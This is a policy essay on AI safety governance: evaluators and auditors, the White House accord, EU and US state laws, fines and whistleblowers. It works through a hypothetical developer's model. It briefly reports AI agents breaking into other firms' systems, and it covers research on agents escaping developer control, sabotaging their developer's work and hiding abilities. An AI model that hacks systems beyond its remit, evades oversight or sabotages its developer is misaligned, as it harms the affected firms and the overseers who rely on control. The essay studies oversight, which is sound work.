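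The proposal did not postpone the separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Europe was therefore more willing to delay rules for the many companies that use AI than for the few that build the most capable models. That was better for safety thresholds than delaying the developers' duties instead would have been.

### What China limits

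China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, explicitly adopt the government's policy of treating development and security as equally important. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register the service. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. For example, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer.

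That is a more precise number than most Western frameworks contain, but it mainly measures harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. The standard's first category of harm is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public, so a Chinese company like Larkfield could train and use a model like Heron in-house without registering it.

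Chinese institutions have begun to address the more extreme dangers. Version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, proposed a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross. Neither document legally requires a company to stop training.

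China's government also keenly promotes AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. In April of that year, Xi Jinping had called on the Communist Party's leadership to pursue self-reliance in AI and to build systems that warn of its risks and respond to them.

### Would restraint hand over the lead?

Politicians in Washington often argue that American limits would let China win. Chinese policymakers have a similar reason not to slow down, since they see American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. If both are right, the original payoff table applies and neither government should stop first.

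The American argument is partly correct. No Chinese law would require a company to halt because its model had reached a dangerous level of cyber ability, so there is no guarantee that China would match a long American halt. But Chinese companies do face real controls before public release, so it is wrong to say that they develop AI without restraint.

The argument also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. In Gan's model of two states, the follower at first made most of its progress by picking up the leader's advances. If China progresses in a similar way, an American slowdown would slow China as well. It would not stop China, and the effect would shrink as the gap closed, so this supports a pause of months better than one of several years.

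Most limits set developers back far less than a long halt would. Publishing a framework or letting outsiders test a model takes weeks of staff time. The American government evidently did not believe that every restriction would lose the country its lead, because in June it took American companies' most advanced models off the market for more than two weeks. In March the Pentagon began removing a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". In both cases the government put another aim ahead of keeping the most capable AI in use. Fear of China is therefore a reason to ask how burdensome a particular limit is and how long it lasts, but it is not enough to decide whether to have one.

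### A customer that also makes the rules

It is doubtful that a government will enforce a safety limit on a model it wants to use itself. The Pentagon, as a customer, asked for fewer restrictions and used state powers against the supplier that refused. An administration that has promised to win a race also has a reason not to find that its leading company must stop. If a model's dangerous ability is useful for spying or war, the government may forbid public release while using the model in secret. The weights could then still be stolen, and the model itself could still misbehave. In April, while the government was defending the blacklist in court, news reports cited by Lin described the National Security Agency deploying an earlier Mythos model.

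Refusing a government that can close its markets is harder for a company than refusing a customer, and courts don't reliably protect companies that refuse. Judge Lin took 17 days to block the measures before her, but the Washington judges deferred to the Pentagon over the same company's conduct.

The reply is that only a state can bind every domestic company at once. If a law stops both Larkfield and its rival until their protections are ready, neither loses customers to the other or has to guess what the other will do. No company can give its competitors that assurance, and an agreement among them to slow down could break competition law. In Gan's example of three labs, a common pace made catastrophe far less likely, and no lab could have achieved that alone.

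The reply is right that only a state can hold every developer to the same limit, but in 2026 the American government did not do so. Its blacklist and its Commerce order both applied only to Anthropic. The blacklist sent business to Anthropic's rivals, and the order left them free to keep selling while Fable 5 was offline. A government would have to publish a limit and apply it to every developer whose model reaches it. Giving enforcement to an agency that does not buy the models, with a court able to review the evidence, would also help. Even then, the rule would not bind foreign developers, and fear of them would be the government's main temptation to relax it.

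## Outside evaluators and auditors

Any agency, court or customer that wants to hold a developer to a safety limit needs evidence that the developer did not write itself. Outsiders can test a model, review the developer's written case that its risks are acceptable, or audit whether the developer did what it promised. People often call all of this "auditing", but the three jobs answer different questions and need different access:

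| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk report | Auditing conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and can anyone get past its protections? | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | Did the company keep its own rules? |
| Access needed | The model, including internal versions and one that does not refuse | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Training and security logs, records of decisions, private interviews with staff |
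| What comes out | Scores, and a list of attacks that worked | A critique of the argument | A finding that the company complied or did not |
| Who usually publishes | The tester or the developer, by agreement | The reviewer, after the company removes secrets | No settled practice |

Suppose Larkfield announces that it has stopped training Heron. To check this, an auditor would need records of what ran on Larkfield's chips and a chance to question engineers without their managers present. Testers could confirm that Heron breaks into seven of ten hardened systems, and reviewers could look for flaws in Larkfield's argument that its protections contain the danger, but neither group would learn whether the training had stopped. Even a good audit result is limited, because a company can faithfully follow rules that are too weak.

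### What outside evaluators do now

Testing is the most established of the three. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, has access to models because developers agree to provide it. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said the tests were not meant to designate any system as safe.

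The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the June export order against Anthropic. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws gave an attacker control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome findings that they can fix quickly and would be embarrassed to ignore, but a finding that called for a four-month halt would strain their relationship with CAISI much more.

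METR has had greater access to the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the risk that AI agents used by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see confidential evidence about their controls. METR gave each company a private report. The companies then decided which confidential evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control over the rest.

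METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. To reach this view, METR used five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

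Anthropic did not have to commission these reviews. Version 3.0 of its policy added a requirement to have Risk Reports reviewed, but it depends on how capable the models are, and in February 2026 the company said its current models did not yet trigger it.

In October, Anthropic went beyond the policy. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as additional evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

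The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on this speedup. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

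In the spring report, by contrast, METR said that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Closer access gives evaluators better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be a trade secret. Readers of the November assessment know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR's rough account of how much it mattered.

### Four levels of assurance

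Readers told only that "outside experts examined the model" cannot know whether the experts spent two days with the public version or six months with the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
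| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly judges a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all the most capable AI |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less on trust across the company's systems, decisions and risks | Not yet feasible |
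| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 auditor would test Heron and accept Larkfield's statement that training had stopped. A level 2 auditor would also check how Larkfield had allocated its computing power and interview the people who ran it. A level 4 auditor could rule out the possibility that Larkfield had kept false logs and moved the training to another data centre. METR's reviews of risk reports look like level 1 work, since a company that lied consistently could probably have misled them. A team that can use internal tools every day is moving towards level 2.

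Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions, and to expire when one of them stops being true. For example, a report on Heron would expire when Larkfield gave the model new tools, because the auditor had never seen it use them.

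Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would like to, including METR, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors. Even so, they say that no one can yet achieve the two highest levels, an admission that would not be expected from someone selling audits. They do not claim that any existing audit could catch someone determined to cheat.

### The White House accord

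On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
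- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The two-page text leaves open whether any of this should become law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the commitments, which Trump described as "morally binding."

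The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
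| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping the accord |

The companies committed to hiring an auditor but not to finishing an audit, which has no deadline. They face no penalty for missing any of the deadlines that do exist. They promise only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

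The dates are also in an odd order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor will presumably check. A company could use that month well by asking the auditor which standards can be verified, but it could also write standards that it already meets.

None of the four layers contains a capability threshold or a duty to stop. An auditor under the accord could truthfully report that Larkfield monitors Heron well even as Larkfield trains it past the limit. The accord's main contribution is that all six companies, including some that had shown little interest in outside scrutiny, have accepted that an outsider should look at their controls. Each company will negotiate its own terms, and what the outsider can achieve depends on them.

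### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Larkfield is looking for an auditor. One firm asks for six weeks, all the logs and private interviews. Another offers to spend a week reading documents for a tenth of the price. If the accord accepts either audit, Larkfield saves money and trouble by choosing the second, and the careful firm must lower its standards or lose the business. An employee of the audit firm A-LIGN warns of this kind of undercutting in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Both work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may sell them, but the incentive they describe is real.

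It also weakens deterrence. With the earlier numbers, Larkfield gains 1 by breaking its limit alone and faces a penalty of 3 if an auditor reports it. Suppose the auditor has an even chance of noticing the breach, and then reports it with probability q. Larkfield keeps the limit when

0.5 × q × 3 ≥ 1, so q must be at least two-thirds.

An auditor that fails to report more than one in three of the breaches it notices therefore no longer deters Larkfield, however skilled its staff are. Even without a bribe, an auditor that hopes to keep a client for next year can describe a breach as an "area for improvement" instead of reporting it.

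Existing arrangements divide the power over evaluators in different ways:

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired under the accord | The company | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| AI Security Institute | The British government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The developer, by withholding its next model |

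METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs the company's permission to evaluate its models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows, and is socially too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

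His point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The charge that METR is too friendly fits its record less well, since METR publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence in another. But neither finding delayed a product. Nobody yet knows what METR would write, or how long it would be allowed to stay, if its conclusion threatened a launch.

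### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company loses its power over its auditor. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, some factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as a signatory of the accord will.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator on 473 plants. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

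- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

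Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the treatment group relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. The effect was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits or the legal penalties.

### What carries over to AI

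The trial's clearest lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires and pays it. The accord's signatories could pay auditors through a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors for fixed terms. Even with six companies and perhaps three qualified auditors, assignment by lottery would prevent an auditor from winning its next job by pleasing its last client. A company could object to an auditor that also worked for its rival, but could not choose the replacement.

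Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. They call for an urgent search for alternatives to having the audited company pay.

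Repeat checks could work even better for AI tests than for smokestacks. Emissions change from day to day, so the technicians in Gujarat had to return soon after the auditor. If Larkfield must keep a frozen copy of Heron, a second team can rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same model months later.

This doesn't work for judgements about risk. Gujarat had numerical limits, so a technician could show that a reading was false. METR wrote in November that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A bonus for accuracy doesn't help if nobody knows the right answer. The Gujarat reforms therefore suit narrow factual questions best, such as whether training stopped on a given date or who had access to the weights.

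The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The worst polluters cleaned up most because more truthful reports exposed them to these penalties. Under the accord, by contrast, an honest auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board. The trial gives good reason to expect better reports from independent AI auditors, but much less reason to expect safer conduct if a bad report has no consequences.

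### Scarce experts, leaked secrets and false comfort

Few people can judge whether a model is hiding an ability, and AI companies already employ many of them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

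Cotra is right about the largest question, whether a model is safe, but many promises in safety frameworks are more ordinary. An experienced auditor with access to the logs can establish whether Larkfield ran its tests on time, whether it tested a version that refused requests, and who approved the launch. Having auditors start with these questions would free the scarce specialists to work on the rest. It would also discourage testing failures that make a dangerous model look harmless.

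Leaks are a more awkward problem because attackers who cannot break into a developer may try its auditor. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

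Letting evaluators read secrets only on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk, and Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive material to part of the audit team. But working on the company's computers makes evaluators somewhat less independent, since the company may be able to see what they are looking into. An auditor could also pass on to one client what it learned from another. Using a separate team for each client would help, and so would publishing only whether Larkfield kept its limit, without Heron's test scores.

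An audit can also do harm by reassuring people too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have protections that fail badly. A careful auditor catches 16 of the 20, so 4 of the 84 models that pass are bad, or about 5 percent. A hasty auditor catches only 4, so 16 of the 96 that pass are bad, or about 17 percent. The hasty audit barely improves on the original 20 percent, yet companies that pass either audit can advertise that they passed. Publishing the level of assurance, the access the auditor had and the questions it did not examine would help customers tell the two audits apart.

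A harder objection to answer is that nobody has to act on an auditor's findings. METR can publish that a report fails to support its conclusion, and Anthropic can still release its next model. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems, but its members have a duty to shareholders who may want the launch. A company could bind itself a little by promising to answer every finding publicly before releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues would also have governments require audits of the AI they buy and require developers to carry insurance for AI-related risks. A bad audit could then lose Larkfield a contract or raise its premiums, even without a law requiring audits. But customers and insurers can react only to findings they are allowed to see.

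## Laws that hold companies to their thresholds

Three laws give governments some power to act when an auditor finds that a company has broken its limit. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to the most capable models, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What each law requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (CSET, 2025). Article 55 requires these developers to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

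The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) holds signatories to thresholds that they choose themselves within certain limits. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply with the law. The thresholds must cover weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. For each danger, signatories must set measurable levels of capability and forecast when their models will pass the highest level reached so far. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing.

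A signatory can change its framework, but it must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must also remain "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the office a report justifying the decision, with its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

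SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves more decisions to the company. Its main duties, to publish a framework and follow it, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers can change their framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

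The final text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, copies most of this. It adds an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and ask for further reports. The earlier version, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), required an annual audit by an independent third party, which the final law omits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation now costs at most $1 million, and each later one at most $3 million.

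| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company, within the Code's limits | The company | The company |
| How the company may change it | Record the reasons, notify the AI Office and stay at the state of the art | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
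| Who checks | The Commission, which can demand access to the model | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | The new state office reviews incident reports |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Does a rival's conduct excuse a lower standard? | No, with one exception for security | Not in the law, but a company's framework could allow it | Same as SB 53 |

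The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. A signatory of the EU Code whose model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, would have five days to report the breach if it was serious. Under the two state laws, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably go unreported unless it caused a billion dollars in damage, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

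Under the EU exception in the last row, a company need not follow the Code's rules for securing a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little. That is sensible for each company, but one reckless release can remove the duty for every weaker model.

California's law is stricter than some companies' frameworks about information that rivals' models already provide. A developer can disregard the risk from public information only if that information is available from a source other than an AI model. Larkfield could not dismiss the risk from Heron's advice on making a weapon just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

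### A company's own framework or an outside standard

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to do what it has said it will do, whereas an outside standard requires it to reach a level of safety that someone else has chosen. The first kind of requirement can be used against a company that secretly breaks its own limit, but not against one that changes the limit first.

If Larkfield keeps training Heron after the model crosses the company's published limit, it violates SB 53. But Larkfield could instead narrow the meaning of "well-protected systems", continue training and publish the new wording with a page of reasons. Nobody has to approve those reasons. Larkfield has 30 days to publish the change, so it may be able to launch Heron before anyone outside the company sees the new wording.

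Both state laws do prohibit Larkfield from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield could not claim to have kept the old limit, or invent a scientific reason for the new one. The laws make it riskier to rewrite a limit secretly, but they do not stop a company from openly choosing a weaker one because its rival is five weeks from launch.

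Making a promise enforceable also gives a company a reason to promise less. OpenAI decided to publish a separate framework for its legal duties and keep the practices that go beyond them elsewhere, as a careful lawyer would recommend. The state laws penalise a company for breaking its legal framework, so they are less effective at enforcing promises it makes in other documents.

European law combines the two approaches. Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks whatever their own frameworks say, so the Commission could still find Larkfield in breach if it weakened its limit. The requirement to stay at the state of the art also makes it harder for a company to fall behind more careful rivals. But the company first judges which risks are acceptable, and the Commission would have to show that this judgement was wrong, which is harder than showing that a model had exceeded a number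 in a statute.

A legislature could prevent last-minute rewriting without choosing any thresholds itself. It could let companies strengthen a limit immediately but make them wait six months before a weaker one took effect. Larkfield would then have to decide whether to loosen its limit long before it knew how close its rival's launch would be. None of the three laws has such a rule.

### What the fines would deter

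Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of $50 billion and would gain $500 million by launching Heron four months early. A fine deters the breach only if its amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is at least $500 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the European fines. For Larkfield, a fine of 3 percent of turnover is $1.5 billion. To deter a violation that gains it $500 million, the chance of paying that fine must be at least 500 ÷ 1,500, or one in three. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, about ten minutes of Larkfield's revenue. Even if California always caught the violation, Larkfield would still be $499 million better off.

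| Gain from launching early | Chance of paying needed at the EU maximum | Chance of paying needed at SB 53's maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.03% | 50% |
| $100 million | 7% | Cannot deter |
| $500 million | 33% | Cannot deter |
| $1.5 billion | 100% | Cannot deter |
| $3 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each of the 120 days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $120 million, still less than a quarter of the gain.

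The European figures are optimistic because they assume the largest possible fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must hear its defence and show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The fine must also be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. A fine of $400 million would not deter Larkfield, even if the company were certain to receive it.

Losing access to customers could cost a company more than a fine. If Larkfield earns $10 billion a year in Europe, two months off the market would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine. Unlike a fine, an order to withdraw the model would also stop people from using it while lawyers argued about the breach.

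SB 53 has some force even though California's fine is small. A lawsuit by the attorney general would embarrass Larkfield and could expose records that help injured people sue. The law probably has its greatest effect on companies that intend to comply anyway, because it forces them to write down their procedures and makes their lawyers check that public claims are true. It would do little to restrain a company willing to pay the fine for a head start.

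### Enforcement so far

The Commission has had its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall.

Its first test came quickly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents hacked other firms. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month over agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other firms.

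Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion would help the companies if the models that broke out were still prototypes, but much less if they were already on sale, since Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that some internal use can count as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company provides to others.

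The breadth of the exclusion matters for any limit that applies during training. Signatories to the Code promise to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable, but the Code is a guide to the Act and cannot extend the Act's reach. If the exclusion is broad, Larkfield could train Heron past its limit and use it for research without breaking European law, as long as it did not put the model on the market. California's law is clearer because it requires a company's framework to cover the risks of internal use.

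In the United States, consumer law may offer another way to enforce safety promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

The legal theory is that a company deceives its customers if it advertises a safety limit and then ignores it. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choice. If Larkfield advertised to banks that it had halted training while secretly training Heron, the case would be fairly strong. The FTC would have a much harder time challenging an open withdrawal like Anthropic's, especially when the policy had always allowed revisions.

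Even a successful case might not deter much, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. Consumer law also protects customers, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. SB 53's ban on false statements avoids this problem because the state does not need to find a customer who relied on the false statement.

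State enforcement will be hard for outsiders to follow. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymous, combined information. Readers might learn how many incidents companies reported, but not whose models were involved.

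### Employees who report a breach

Larkfield's engineers would know that training had continued long before a regulator did, so protecting them can greatly increase the chance of detection. Suppose an auditor has a 20 percent chance of finding the breach and an employee has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 percent. This is just above the one-in-three chance needed for the maximum European fine to deter Larkfield, though neither the auditor nor the employee would be enough alone.

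SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

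An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This burden matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

An engineer who runs Larkfield's chips may not be among the employees SB 53 protects. SB 53 leaves in place an older state law that protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct, so the engineer could still report that Heron's training broke the published framework. But if Larkfield had rewritten the framework first, continuing the training might not be illegal, and the engineer would have less protection. Neither law was written mainly for people who want to warn the public through a journalist.

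New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the Code lists a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, but a separate EU directive protects whistleblowers.

### Blocked bills in Congress

Several American senators proposed stronger federal rules in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce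 a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Other proposals fared no better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of three measures to advance: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Kennedy then tried and failed to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

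A bill for mandatory safety reviews also failed that month, after a Republican objected to passing it through a shortcut meant for measures that nobody opposes. The objection is little evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner would keep trying to pass it. The bill's failure left the United States without a federal law that requires a developer to stop at a threshold.

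### Licensing, liability and insurance

A power to block unsafe models is weaker than a licensing requirement. Under a licensing law, Larkfield could not release Heron, or perhaps train it, until a regulator had approved its protections. If the government could only block models, Larkfield could release Heron unless an official acted in time. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because without a licensing requirement the public is exposed while officials decide.

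The RAISE Act bars a large developer from operating a model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement about its owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the state does not judge whether the model is safe.

Under a licensing system, a slow or timid regulator could delay useful models for months, and established companies could lobby for rules that keep out newcomers. Licensing would also give the government more power over companies it wants to pressure, as the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. These risks are easier to justify for the few models at the highest thresholds than for every chatbot, particularly if a court can review a refusal to grant a licence.

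Liability makes a company pay for harm after causing it. If Larkfield could expect to pay for every successful attack by Heron, it would have a reason to prevent them even where no regulator had thought to set a limit. The two state laws leave other legal duties in place, so injured people can still sue on other grounds, though the RAISE Act gives them no new right to sue. They would have to show that Heron contributed to the attack, which is difficult if the attacker also used other tools. In New York, Larkfield could argue that someone else was responsible.

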